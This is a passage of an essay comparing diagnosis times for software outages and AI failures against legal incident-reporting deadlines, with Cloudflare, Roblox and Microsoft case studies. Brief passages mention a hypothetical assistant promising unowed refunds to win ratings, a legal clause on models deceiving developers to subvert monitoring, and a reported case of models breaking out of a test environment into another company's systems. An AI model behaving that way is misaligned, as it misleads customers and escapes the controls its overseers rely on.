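# How long incident diagnosis takes: software outages, security breaches and AI failures compared

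## The stages of an incident and the deadlines that run against them

Incident diagnosis is the work of finding out why a technical system failed. Engineers do it after a website goes down, security teams after an intrusion, and AI developers after a model behaves in a way nobody intended. For a long time, this was mostly a company's own concern. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union now require AI developers to report serious incidents to an authority within fixed deadlines, which range from one to fifteen days. It is much less clear how much a developer can know about the cause by then.

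AI incidents have only a short record, but the longer record of software outages and security breaches gives some idea of what to expect. The comparison is valid only if the times cover the same stage of an incident. An incident has several stages, and people who report "how long it took" have often timed different ones.

### One incident by the clock

An incident can be divided into six stages. Onset is when the failure begins, whether or not anyone has noticed. Detection is when the organisation first recognises that something is wrong. In triage, staff judge how bad it is and who should work on it. Mitigation stops the harm, whether or not anyone knows the cause. Diagnosis establishes the cause well enough to predict what will remove the failure. Full repair corrects the underlying defect, remedies the damage and adds safeguards against a repeat.

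Suppose a company sells train tickets online. At 10:00 on a Thursday its engineers start releasing a new version of the payment software, which contains sixty separate changes. At 10:12 the first payments fail (onset). At 10:31 an alarm alerts the engineer on duty (detection). By 10:45 she has worked out that about one payment in five is failing, seemingly at random, that the rest of the site is fine, and that she needs two colleagues (triage). At 10:52 they start restoring the previous version, and at 11:04 the failures stop (mitigation). At this point they know that the fault arrived with the new version, but not what it was.

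Diagnosis, the search for the cause, begins after lunch. By 15:00 the engineers have found the one change, out of sixty, that brings the failures back. It cut how long the payment software waits for the railcard database to reply, from five seconds to one. That alone doesn't explain the failures, because a slow reply should at worst lose the customer a discount. At 17:30 one of the engineers finds the explanation in three-year-old code that treats a missing reply as if the bank had refused the card. Diagnosis ends when she corrects that code, leaving the one-second limit in place, and the test payments go through. The corrected version goes out the following Tuesday, along with a better alarm and refunds for customers who had retried and paid twice.

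Detection took 19 minutes. Customers had trouble for 52 minutes, 33 of them after the alarm. Diagnosis came 7 hours and 18 minutes after onset, and full repair took five days. Each of these is a correct answer to how long the incident took, and published figures differ in which interval they measure. Outage records usually time the disturbance that users felt. Breach statistics give either dwell time (days from an intruder's first access to detection) or a pair of figures, time to identify and time to contain. None of these is a time to diagnosis, which readers generally have to find in written accounts of single incidents.

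The step at 10:52 is a rollback, which means returning a system to an earlier version or setting. Rollbacks are the main reason mitigation so often comes before diagnosis, because engineers only need to know that a particular release introduced the problem. *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter of Google's handbook on keeping large services running, describes a release that took down a critical service despite thorough testing. The engineer responsible rolled it back immediately and the outage lasted four minutes, hardly long enough to understand an interaction that the tests had missed.

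Sometimes diagnosis has to come before mitigation. Lunney, Lueder and Beyer (2017), in *Postmortem Action Items*, suggest that a team ask after an incident whether it could have understood the root cause sooner and so rolled back faster. If several things changed shortly before the failure, someone has to do a little diagnosis to know which change to reverse. Some failures can't be rolled back at all, such as when a program has erased the disks.

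### Postmortems, triggers and root causes

That last example comes from a postmortem, the written account that engineers produce after an incident. At Google, a postmortem records what happened, its impact, what staff did to mitigate or resolve it, the root causes, and follow-up actions to prevent a recurrence. Teams write one when visible downtime exceeds some threshold, when any data is lost, when an on-call engineer has to intervene, for example with a rollback, or when an incident takes too long to resolve. They also write one when monitoring fails, because that usually means a person discovered the problem manually.

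Google's second *Postmortem Culture* chapter, from a companion handbook, describes the erased disks. Google keeps racks of machines in other companies' data centres, where they relay traffic and store copies of content close to users. When Google retires a rack, an automated process lists its machines and wipes every machine on the list. In this incident the wipe succeeded but a later step failed, so engineers ran the process again to see why. The rack now had no active machines, so the list was empty, and the software treated an empty list as "no filter" instead of "no machines". Within minutes it had wiped all the machines in these racks worldwide. Few users noticed, because their traffic went to Google's main data centres and was only slightly slower. Reinstalling the machines took two days, and auditing the automation and adding checks took several weeks.

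The trigger is the event that set the failure off, here the second run. The root cause is the underlying defect that let it happen, here the misread empty list and the lack of an adequate limit on how many machines the process could take offline at once. A team that identified only the trigger would have learned never to retry a failed retirement, but an empty list from another source would still have done the same damage. Google did have a similar incident three years later, but it was smaller and slower, which the company credits to the follow-up actions from the first. In the ticket seller's case, the shortened time limit is the trigger and the three-year-old code is the root cause. An engineer who stopped investigating at 15:00 would have found only the trigger.

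Investigators can always ask another question, such as why nobody tested for an empty list or who reviewed that code. Lunney and colleagues recommend asking why repeatedly, but they think ending the chain at a person is rarely productive, since the next tired engineer will make the same mistake if the system still allows it. For measuring time, the practical stopping point is the one in the definition of diagnosis, when the engineers know enough to say which correction will fix the failure and can check that it does.

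In a blameless postmortem, investigators look for contributing causes without accusing any individual or team. They assume that everyone involved meant well and acted sensibly on the information they had. Google traces the practice to healthcare and avionics, where mistakes can kill. The argument for it is that people who expect punishment keep quiet, and then nobody learns the cause. Investigators still record exactly which action led to what.

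### Finding the guilty change

Between 13:00 and 15:00 the ticket seller's engineers used bisection, which means repeatedly halving a list of recent changes until only the faulty one remains. They built a version with the first thirty of the sixty changes and tested it. If it failed, the faulty change was among those thirty, and if it worked, the change was in the other half. They then split the suspect half again. Six tests narrowed the sixty changes to 30, 15, 8, 4, 2 and finally 1, which took two hours at twenty minutes per test.

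Bisecting a list of *n* changes takes about log₂ *n* tests, rounded up. A thousand changes need ten and a million need twenty, so the length of the list matters much less than the test. Bisection works if the engineers have the changes in order, a single change is responsible, and they can tell a good version from a bad one. An intermittent fault makes the last condition slow to meet. When one payment in five fails, a bad version has a 0.8 chance of passing any one trial, so the engineers need 21 clean trials in a row to bring the chance of being fooled below one per cent (0.8²¹ is about 0.009). If the fault struck one payment in a thousand, they would need about 4,600 trials for the same confidence, at almost every halving.

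### Loud bugs, silent faults and learned behaviour

The ticket seller's bug was discrete, because fixing identifiable pieces of code ended the failure, and loud, because payments visibly failed and an alarm went off. Most outages that companies write about publicly are like this.

If the old code had instead charged the full fare when the railcard reply was missing, every payment would have succeeded, but some customers would have paid a third too much. This is a silent fault. It is just as discrete, but it produces wrong results without a crash, an error message or an alarm. The company might learn of it five weeks later from a customer complaint. By then, at sixty changes a week, about 300 changes could be responsible, and bisection would need nine tests instead of six. The silence would delay detection by five weeks but add perhaps one hour to finding the change.

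A learned-behaviour failure can occur without any fault in the code. Suppose the company also runs a chat assistant, a language model that it trains further on conversations that customers rated highly. Customers like hearing that they will get their money back, and after some months the assistant starts promising refunds that the company does not owe. It learned this behaviour from the data and the ratings. The company can still roll back to last month's model, so mitigation may be quick. Diagnosis is harder, because there may be no single conversation whose removal would fix the behaviour, and testing each suspected cause can mean training a model again.

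These categories can overlap, because "loud" and "silent" describe how people notice a failure, while "learned" describes its type of cause. A learned behaviour can be obvious or nearly invisible. In practice, the labels are mostly useful for predicting which stage will take the most time.

### What the deadlines require

Four legal texts set the main deadlines. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The reporting rules of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act are in the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) and take effect on 1 January 2027. The EU AI Act's *Article 73* covers high-risk AI systems in Europe, such as those used in hiring or policing. Article 33 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation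 (GDPR) of 2016 covers breaches of personal data, whether or not AI is involved, so it would apply to a company that leaked its users' conversations with a chatbot.

| Law | Time allowed | What starts the clock | Must the report state the cause? | Is a partial report enough at first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent risk of death or serious injury | Discovering the incident, or discovering the danger | No | Yes; the developer may amend it |
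| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours; 24 hours for the same danger | Determining that an incident has occurred, or learning facts that support a reasonable belief | No | Yes; the developer may amend it |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | The provider, or in some cases the organisation using the system, becoming aware | Only a likely link between the system and the harm | Yes; a complete report must follow |
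| GDPR, Article 33 | 72 hours where feasible | The organisation responsible for the data becoming aware of the breach | No; its nature, likely consequences and the measures taken | Yes, in phases |

None of these deadlines runs from the onset of a failure, so they limit only what happens after detection. An organisation that takes five weeks, or a year, to notice a failure has not missed any of them.

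California and New York require the same four items: the date, why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The ticket seller's engineer could have supplied the equivalent by 10:45, at the end of triage. Both laws let a developer file an amended report if it learns more, but neither reporting section requires one, so a developer could comply with those sections without ever explaining why the incident happened.

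Deciding whether an event qualifies can take more work than the form suggests. California's definition covers unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training has adjusted) that results in death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and a model's use of deceptive techniques against its own developer to subvert controls or monitoring. The first three involve identifiable harm. The deception clause requires no injury, but it applies only outside tests designed to provoke such behaviour, and only where the conduct shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Calling an output deceptive is a claim about how the model came to produce it. A developer could spend a good while on that question before agreeing that it had "discovered" an incident, and its 15 days would not begin until then. New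 York's wording leaves less room for this delay, since a reasonable belief is enough to start the 72 hours.

Article 73 requires the provider to report immediately once it has established a causal link between the AI system and the incident, or the reasonable likelihood of one, and in any case within the outer limit. After a death, suspicion of a link is enough. The link is between the system and the harm, so a provider may have to report that a hospital's software is suspected of contributing to a patient's death while the defect in the software or its training data may still be unknown. The provider must then investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action, but the Article sets no date for the complete report.

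It also requires a provider to tell the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect later evaluation of the causes. The requirement does not mention emergency mitigation, so a plain rollback is probably permissible. However, an engineer who reverts a system and then experiments on it to see what went wrong could come close to breaching this rule.

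The reporting duty in Article 73 is formally in force, but it seems unlikely to have much effect before December 2027. According to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the July 2026 amendments, the Act as a whole applies from 2 August 2026. The amendments postpone the rules that classify systems as high-risk and set their requirements, to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. They do not postpone Article 73, but it concerns high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems those are mostly do not apply yet.

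Developers of the largest general-purpose models have a separate duty, which the amendments did not postpone. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes Article 55, which requires providers of models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay" but sets no deadline in days. The European Commission says that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

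A prominent case under that duty came in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of its own models and the models broke out of the test environment and into some of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly and to the AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by November the Commission had gone back to OpenAI and Anthropic to ask how many recent incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in their safety practices as a result.

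Engineers' practice suggests that a 72-hour report can contain little information. Google's example of a prompt postmortem is one that the team circulated less than a week after the incident closed, and its bad example came out after four months. A report due in 72 hours will often go in before the postmortem is written. One due in 15 days could draw on a postmortem if the incident was short. This is one company's idea of good practice, not a measurement, but Google has conducted thousands of postmortems, and a developer facing its first serious incident is unlikely to be quicker.

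There is little sign that New York based its 72-hour deadline on evidence about how long incidents take to diagnose. City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) describes a bargain in which Governor Kathy Hochul proposed California's wording almost verbatim, with its 15 days, and legislators won back the 72 hours of their original bill, along with the reasonable-belief trigger. They gave up a further requirement to report threats that a company believed to be imminent. Nobody in that account bases an argument on how long outages or breaches take to explain. In the findings that open SB 53, California's legislature justifies timely reporting by the need to inform public authorities promptly of emerging risks, but cites no evidence on how long investigations last. New York's drafters may well have borrowed their figure from the GDPR,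 which also sets 72 hours, but the reporting section gives no reason for the choice.

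## Two software outages, from first symptom to known cause

The time engineers take to explain an outage varies so much that legislators in New York or California could have used it to support almost any deadline. Cloudflare, which filters and delivers traffic for other companies' websites, had its worst outage since 2019 on 18 November 2025 and published the cause the same day. When the game platform Roblox went down in October 2021, its engineers spent two days on four wrong explanations, and they understood one of the two real causes only after players had returned. Both companies published detailed accounts with clock times, so readers can trace how the engineers spent those hours.

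### Cloudflare, 18 November 2025

Cloudflare's proxy software runs a series of checks on each request to a customer's website before passing it on. One check, Bot Management, uses a machine-learning model to score how likely the request is to come from a program instead of a person. The model bases this score on traits of the request called "features", which are listed in a file. A database query regenerates the file every five minutes, and Cloudflare sends each new version to every machine on its network so that the model keeps up with new kinds of bot.

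According to Cloudflare's (2025) postmortem, engineers began changing the permissions on that database at 11:05 UTC. The database has one set of tables that people query and an underlying set that holds the data. Users who listed a table's columns had previously seen only those in the first set, but after the change they saw those in both. This was a sensible security improvement, but the query that produced the feature file did not specify which set to read, so it began returning duplicates.

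The proxy sets aside memory for at most 200 features, and the model used about 60. The enlarged file had more than 200, so the newer version of the proxy crashed when loading it, and visitors saw an error page. (Cloudflare also writes that the file doubled in size, which would make only about 120 features, so its published figures don't explain how the file exceeded the limit.) The older version of the proxy, which some customers were still using, did not crash. It silently gave every request a bot score of zero, and customers who blocked bots based on that score would have turned away real people. If every customer had still been on the old version, Cloudflare would probably have taken longer to notice the fault.

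The first errors reached customers at 11:28 according to Cloudflare's timeline, although its introduction gives 11:20. ThousandEyes' *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025), which draws on outside monitoring, puts the start at about 11:30. An automated test detected the problem at 11:31. Engineers began investigating at 11:32 and had opened an incident call by 11:35.

Cloudflare's engineers then spent about an hour and a half on the wrong part of the system. The earliest symptom seemed to be slow responses from Workers KV, a storage service that other Cloudflare products rely on, so they tried to restore it by redirecting traffic and limiting accounts. Some also suspected an attack, because the network kept recovering and then failing again, which is unusual for an internal error. Cloudflare's public status page had gone down too, although it runs entirely on other companies' infrastructure,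 so it looked as if someone was attacking both at once. There had also been a recent run of very large attacks from Aisuru, a network of hijacked devices.

The status page turned out to be a coincidence. The recoveries happened because Cloudflare was introducing the new permissions gradually. Every five minutes the query ran on some part of the database, and it produced a bad file only if that part already had the new permissions. The timing pointed to something that ran every five minutes, but this is much easier to see once you know about the file.

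Cloudflare does not name a single observation that led its engineers to abandon the attack theory. Some of the evidence must have changed without their intervention, because once the whole database had the new permissions, every file was bad and the network stopped recovering. ThousandEyes points out that the errors also indicated a fault in processing on the servers, not difficulty in reaching them. By 13:37 the engineers were confident that the feature file was responsible. The best evidence came at 14:24, when they tested an older copy of the file and the service recovered, since changing the file would not have stopped an attack.

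At 13:05 they had already switched Workers KV and a login product to an earlier version of the proxy, where the fault did less harm. After the successful test they stopped production of new files, and by 14:30 a good file was in place worldwide and most traffic was flowing. The last services recovered at 17:06, after a backlog of login attempts had overloaded the customer dashboard for most of an hour. The postmortem came out that evening, according to Krebs on Security (2025).

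Diagnosis took 2 hours 9 minutes if it ended when the engineers became confident about the file, or just under 3 hours if it ended when the test confirmed it. The main mitigation came after the test. For that, the engineers had to know which file to restore, but not why it had grown. They could trace the growth back to the permission change once the network was running again.

### Roblox, October 2021

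At the time of its outage, Roblox ran more than 18,000 servers and 170,000 containers (self-contained packages of running software). At this scale, programs need a directory to find each other because their addresses keep changing. Roblox used Consul, a directory made by HashiCorp. Five machines held the authoritative copy, and one of them, the leader, passed every update to the others. The software that started containers and the software that stored passwords both depended on Consul, so if it failed, nearly everything else would too.

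On 28 October at 13:37 Pacific time, engineers noticed that the password store was slow and that one Consul machine was working unusually hard. Players noticed nothing yet. Updates to Consul, which normally took under 300 milliseconds, were taking about two seconds. By 16:35 half the usual number of players had gone, and a complete outage followed. Roblox (2022) lists the attempts at repair in its postmortem:

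| Time | Suspected cause | What the team tried | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 Oct, afternoon | A slow machine | Replaced one Consul machine | No improvement |
| 28 Oct, until 19:00 | Too much traffic | Moved most of Consul to machines with twice as many processor cores | Updates still took about 2 seconds |
| 29 Oct, 02:00–04:00 | A bad internal state | Restored Consul from a copy made at the start of the outage | Healthy at first, then slow again |
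| 29 Oct, 04:00 to 30 Oct, 02:00 | Thousands of containers reconnecting at once | Cut use of Consul to a minimum and reintroduced it slowly | Healthy at first, then slow again |
| 30 Oct, 02:00–12:00 | The new machines with more cores | Went back to the original size | No improvement |

Roblox counts four failed diagnoses because it treats the restoration as an attempted repair, not a theory of the cause. The ideas were reasonable, since machines do wear out and services do outgrow their hardware, but testing them was very slow. To test whether reconnecting containers were the cause, the team spent about twelve hours reducing other software's use of Consul, for example by having each program check in every ten minutes instead of every minute. They then waited up to ten more hours for the failure to return.

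Until 02:00 on 30 October, the team had searched the services that used Consul for whatever was overloading it. They then studied Consul itself and found that updates were blocking one another for long periods. Records of where the processors spent their time eventually pointed to streaming, a newer way of distributing updates that normally saves work. The team turned it off everywhere, and by 15:51, 50 hours after the first symptom, the typical update time was back to 300 milliseconds.

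HashiCorp explained that streaming sends updates through fewer internal channels than the older method. When a system has very heavy reading and writing at the same time, too many operations compete for the same channel and updates get stuck. The competition was worse on the larger machines, so the team's upgrade on the first evening may have made the problem worse. HashiCorp had tested streaming at a similar scale without seeing the problem, which occurs only when there are many streams and their contents change rapidly.

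Turning off streaming solved only part of the problem. Some machines still became slow whenever Consul made them the leader. The team did not know why, so they worked around the problem by preventing those machines from staying leader, and continued the recovery. This was surely the right decision with millions of players waiting.

HashiCorp's engineers found the reason in the days after the outage. Consul keeps a log of recent updates in a file managed by BoltDB, a widely used storage library. When Consul deletes old entries, BoltDB keeps the file the same size and adds the empty space to a list for reuse. At Roblox the file had grown to 4.2 gigabytes, of which only 489 megabytes was real data. The list of empty spaces had nearly a million entries and took up 7.8 megabytes. Consul added at most 16 kilobytes to the log at a time, but BoltDB wrote out the entire list with each addition, which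 meant writing nearly 500 times as much bookkeeping as data.

Both faults were harder to find because some of Roblox's most important monitoring systems depended on Consul. When Consul became unhealthy, the engineers lost data they needed to find out why, though they could still see update times and processor load. Roblox has since removed the dependency and added alerts for Consul and BoltDB. The programmer Simon Willison, linking to the postmortem in January 2022, wondered what kind of monitoring would have helped to identify a cause like this. Independent monitoring would have helped, but it might not have been enough for the BoltDB fault, because someone would have had to think in advance of measuring a list of empty spaces.

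The team spent a night rebuilding the system's temporary data stores. This took longer than it should have, partly because restoring Consul from the old copy two days earlier had probably left incorrect scheduling data behind. Players came back gradually on 31 October, and everyone had access by 16:45. Roblox calls this a 73-hour outage and Willison (2022) calls it 72 hours, but just over 75 hours passed between the first symptom and full access.

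### What each company could have written by each deadline

If Cloudflare had been required to report after one hour, it might have described an attack. Within 24 hours, it had published a nearly complete report. At 72 hours or 15 days, it would have had little to add about the cause, but more about repairs.

Roblox would have been in a much worse position at 24 hours. By 13:37 on 29 October, its engineers could have said that Consul was failing, that this had taken down most of the company's services, and that new hardware had not helped. That report would have been useful to an authority that wanted to know what was happening. If the engineers had also given a cause, they would probably have named the reconnecting containers, which were not the cause.

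At 72 hours Roblox was letting players back in. It could have reported that streaming was a major cause, that turning it off had helped a lot, and that some machines were still slow for unknown reasons. Roblox and HashiCorp kept refining their understanding during the week after the outage. By 12 November, 15 days after the outage began, Roblox could have explained both faults, and the two companies knew nearly everything in the postmortem.

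Roblox published its postmortem about two and a half months after the outage. It writes that it could have posted something sooner but wanted to make significant progress on reliability first. A postmortem's publication date can therefore badly overstate how long diagnosis took. Cloudflare published its account the same day and may have missed something in its hurry, although only the number of features it reports looks doubtful.

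### Why one took hours and the other took days

Cloudflare's engineers had several advantages in finding the cause. They had changed something less than half an hour before the failure, the newer proxy crashed with an error in one particular component, and they could replace the suspect file with an older copy and quickly see a clear result. They still needed two hours to trace the symptoms to the file. The change was introduced gradually, which is normally a safety measure but here made the symptoms more confusing. The file itself went to the entire network at once. Cloudflare has since built Snapstone, a system that releases such files in stages and automatically restores the old version if the network's health declines.

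Roblox did have a recent change it could have reversed. At 14:00 on 27 October, a day before the first symptom, its engineers had turned on streaming for the service that routes traffic and increased the number of machines running that service by half. They did not suspect the change at first because it had worked well for a day. A team with a strict rule of undoing everything from the past 48 hours might have made the breakthrough on the first evening.

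I would be surprised if that had ended the outage, though.

The BoltDB fault was largely unrelated to streaming and would still have slowed some of the leaders. When two faults produce the same symptom, removing one may change little, so engineers can wrongly rule it out. Bisection can mislead them in the same way.

Diagnosis can also be slow when the cause is a recent change. Microsoft's *Azure status history* describes an incident on 30 September 2026 in which some customers' private connections to its cloud began to fail at 20:30 UTC. Monitoring detected the problem thirteen minutes later. Engineers paused updates, shifted traffic and tried to add resources, but this gave only temporary relief. At 01:15, almost five hours after the first failures, they began to roll back a change that had increased the processing time for each operation. The incident ended an hour later.

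Reversing a change may not undo its effects, either. During an outage on 20 February 2026, Cloudflare reverted a faulty change soon after seeing failures, but about 1,100 blocks of customers' internet addresses had already disappeared from its network. The incident ended only when engineers had restored the settings for all of them (Cloudflare, 2026).

### A check from November 2026

The Microsoft 365 outage of 12 November 2026 is a good test of this explanation because the faulty change was months old and several conditions had to combine to expose it. Most users of Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service, lost access to their mailboxes. The outage lasted from 16:20 UTC until 16:10 the next day, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*.

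The defect was in a July update to the gateway servers that connect users to Exchange. *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the defect made operations inside Windows compete for the same resource, and that the problem was worse on machines with more cores. Microsoft missed it because it had tested the update on weaker machines, much as HashiCorp had missed the streaming fault in its tests. Traffic from Teams, the company's chat and meetings service, then moved onto the same gateway at 01:07 UTC on 12 November, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Says More Than 80% of Gateway Servers Went Unresponsive* (2026). Nothing broke until North American traffic peaked fifteen hours later. Each server that froze passed its load to the others, and within two hours more than 80% had stopped responding.

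Microsoft's usual rollback tools could not quickly remove a change that old, so engineers wrote a new update to restore the earlier code. They began installing it at 07:20 UTC on 13 November, according to Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026), so they had identified the faulty code within fifteen hours of onset. The diagnosis was much slower than Cloudflare's and much faster than Roblox's. An old defect and interacting conditions seem to slow diagnosis, but it does not necessarily take days.

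Microsoft gave customers a preliminary report on 15 November, about 72 hours after onset, and a final one on 20 November. The main cause was the same in both, but other details changed. In the preliminary report, Microsoft attributed the loss of nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity to an unrelated problem the day before. In the final report, Microsoft (2026) attributed it to planned maintenance. These may be two descriptions of one event, but an engineer would investigate them differently.

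The account of the damage also changed. Office Watch, working from the preliminary report, told readers that delayed emails had not bounced. According to Slashdot's *Microsoft Admits Some Emails Bounced During Global Outlook Outage, Reveals New Failures* (2026), Microsoft disclosed in its final report that some had, because messages to consumer mailboxes inactive for more than 30 days expired before it could deliver them. At 72 hours, Microsoft could explain the defect correctly but did not have a complete account of whom the defect had affected.

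## What large collections of outage records show

Cloudflare and Roblox published long accounts partly because their outages were unusually bad, so larger collections of records are a better guide to ordinary outages. Google has counted what triggered thousands of its own outages, and a public database called the VOID holds about ten thousand reports from other companies. Neither collection records how long diagnosis takes, but they do show what usually goes wrong and how soon customers usually get their service back. The time to restore service gives a rough idea of how long diagnosis takes.

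### What sets an outage off

Google's engineers record the trigger and root cause of each incident on a standard form, so the company can count them. Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis* gives the eight most common triggers in a sample of thousands of postmortems from 2010 to 2017:

| Trigger | Share |
|---|---|
| Binary push (releasing a new version of a program) | 37% |
| Configuration push (changing its settings) | 31% |
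| Change in user behaviour | 9% |
| Processing pipeline | 6% |
| Change at a service provider | 5% |
| Performance decay | 5% |
| Capacity management | 5% |
| Hardware | 2% |

The two kinds of push add up to 68%. Google's own staff made those changes, usually at a recorded time, and could normally undo them. This is the main reason to expect quick repairs, since an engineer who sees errors begin at 14:05 can look up what went out at 14:00 and roll it back.

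With the other triggers, the engineer has less to undo. If customers have all started using the product differently, she can't reverse that. A service provider's change may be reversible, but it is recorded in the provider's log, and she might spend an hour searching her own before she thinks to call the provider.

The breakdown by root cause is quite different, with Google attributing 41% of outages to software, 20% to failures in the development process, 17% to complex system behaviours, 7% to deployment planning and 3% to network failure. The triggers indicate how fast Google can mitigate an outage, but its engineers still have to find the root cause after a rollback. Complex system behaviours are probably the slowest of these causes to diagnose, if the category covers failures like Roblox's, where the parts went wrong only in combination.

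There are a few reasons to be careful with the 68%. The eight shares add up to exactly 100%, so they may be shares of only the outages with one of the top eight triggers, rather than of all outages. Google also calls for a postmortem after an emergency rollback, which favours outages where there was something to roll back. The figures are almost a decade old.

More recent evidence from other companies supports the same conclusion, though less strongly. Aldea (2025) used a language model to classify 348 reports from the VOID for *Understanding Software Failures Through Incident Report Analysis*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, and found that software changes caused over half of the incidents. Incidents caused by releases and configuration changes were also disproportionately likely to be severe and to need manual repair. A rollback is not always enough to fix them, as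 in Cloudflare's outage of February 2026.

### What the VOID times

Courtney Nash, a researcher at the software company Verica, started the Verica Open Incident Database (VOID) in 2021 to collect public reports of software failures. Its first annual report covered 1,803 of these reports from 598 organisations, going back to 2008. According to ITOps Times, over half of the incidents were resolved externally in under two hours.

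These durations end when the company tells customers that the service is working again, even if its engineers are still looking for the defect, so they don't show how quickly most outages are understood. Nash (2022), in *The Scary Truth About Incident Metrics*, congratulated engineers on their speed but noted that this was "externally, not necessarily internally".

Most of the reports can't be used to measure time to diagnosis, because only a quarter of them identified a root cause, according to Verica. Some companies presumably knew the cause but didn't publish it, and others may have stopped looking once the service came back. People also disagree about whether investigations should name a root cause. Nash thinks that "root cause" is an artificial place to stop an investigation and can lead to blame, and Verica's second annual report described the apparent decline of root cause analysis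 as progress. A company may therefore have understood a failure even if its report gives no root cause, but outsiders can't tell when it reached that understanding.

The reports are a mix of social media posts, status pages, news articles, conference talks and full postmortems. Nash's team records a duration if the writer gives it or enough information to calculate it, and otherwise leaves it blank. USENIX, an association of computing professionals, welcomed the database but warned that public incident reports may be biased or incomplete. Companies choose what to publish, and they may never write up a short failure that few customers noticed.

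The mix of reports in the VOID has also changed. In March 2022 it had 1,856 reports from 610 organisations. *Rethinking Reliability* (Nash, 2022), a conference talk given later that year, described almost 10,000 reports from 613. Such a large increase from almost the same number of organisations suggests that most of the new reports were status-page entries from companies that post a lot of them. One analysis in the talk used about 7,000 incidents from only nine or ten companies. Findings from the larger database therefore apply mostly to a handful of firms.

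Status pages also give only rough durations. Nash calls duration "grey data" because the recorded start and end of an incident depend on decisions that may be automatic, late or never corrected. One of the longest entries she found lasted 116 hours because the video company Wistia was updating some logs, which caused little concern. Duration also depends on which starting point a team chooses. Octopus Deploy, which makes software deployment tools, points out that a team can record a negative duration if it fixes a fault before customers see it.

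The Cloudflare outage of November 2025 gives some idea of the size of the error. Surfing Complexity's *Fun with incident data and statistical process control* (2025), a post on an engineering blog, gives the outage's duration as about 7 hours 40 minutes, based on the company's status page. The last services recovered less than six hours after the first errors, according to the postmortem's timeline. The difference is nearly two hours, which is as long as a typical incident in the VOID.

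### Many short outages and a few very long ones

The same blog post covers 591 incidents from Cloudflare's status-page history for 2025. It excludes maintenance notices, entries without a usable duration, and billing problems, one of which had stayed open for 223 days. Most of the incidents were brief, but the longest, a compatibility problem that Cloudflare classed as minor, lasted about 18 days. The longest major incident, a connectivity problem in Brazil, lasted about six days. The longest critical one was the outage of 18 November.

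Nash found the same skewed distribution of incident durations at every company she examined. Most incidents were short, but a few lasted far longer.

Engineers give two explanations for why some outages last so long. Brooker (2026), in *Meet Alice. Alice is impatient*, writes that the industry has well-known and robust solutions for simple failures, such as the loss of one machine or even one data centre, but not for the failures behind long outages. According to Surfing Complexity, a team that has dealt with its routine failures will mostly meet new and complicated ones. Whether such an incident takes twenty minutes or four hours may depend on whether the person who knows about an obscure component is available. Neither explanation is backed by measurements, but both fit the outage at Roblox, whose engineers needed HashiCorp's help to understand a storage library.

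Nash found no correlation between duration and severity across about 7,000 incidents, apart from a tiny effect at two of the companies. Outages labeled as severe tended to last neither longer nor shorter than the rest. Each company chose the severity labels for its own status page, so this is weak evidence about harm. Still, it gives little support to the idea that developers will diagnose the most serious incidents first.

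Outage durations can vary widely around their median. For example, if they are lognormal, their logarithms follow a bell curve. With a median of 2 hours, which is close to what the VOID suggests, and a standard deviation of 1.5 for the natural logarithm, chosen only for illustration, about two thirds of outages would last between 27 minutes and 9 hours.

The mean of a lognormal distribution is the median multiplied by e^(σ²/2), where σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm. Here this is 2 × e^1.125, or about 6.2 hours, so the average is three times the median and 77% of outages are shorter than average. To find how many outages last longer than *t* hours, divide ln(*t*/2) by 1.5 and look up the result in a table of the bell curve:

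| Duration | Outages that last longer | Their share of all outage hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 50% | 93% |
| 24 hours | 4.9% | 44% |
| 72 hours | 0.8% | 19% |
| 15 days | 0.03% | 2% |

On these assumptions, more than 99% of outages would end before a 72-hour deadline. Roughly one outage in 130 would last as long as Roblox's. But the longest 5% of outages account for nearly half of total downtime.

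The result depends heavily on σ. If σ is 2 instead of 1.5, the median is still 2 hours, but the mean rises to nearly 15 hours and 3.7% of outages last longer than 72 hours, more than four times as many. So knowing that over half of incidents end within two hours is almost no help in estimating how many will still be going on at a legal deadline. The curve's shape is also doubtful. Brooker uses a lognormal curve in his example for convenience and doesn't think it is a particularly good choice for recovery times. Surfing Complexity suggests that incident durations follow a power law, which would make very long outages even more common.

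Brooker mainly explains why customers think outages last longer than companies think they do. A customer who arrives at a random moment during downtime is more likely to arrive in a long outage, because long outages take up more of the downtime. If *X* is the length of an outage, the company's average is E[*X*], while such a customer still has to wait E[*X*²]/(2E[*X*]) on average. In Brooker's example, half of all outages end within 30 minutes and one in a hundred lasts ten hours or more. The company's average is just over an hour, and Brooker says that customers experience a mean of around six. Six hours is actually the average full length of the outage the customer arrives in, and his formula gives a remaining wait of about three. In the two-hour example above, the full length averages 58 hours and the remaining wait 29.

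An official who asked a developer on a random day which incidents were still open would be in the same position as this customer. Most of the incidents the developer listed would be long ones, however quickly it dealt with the others.

### Whether an average can show improvement

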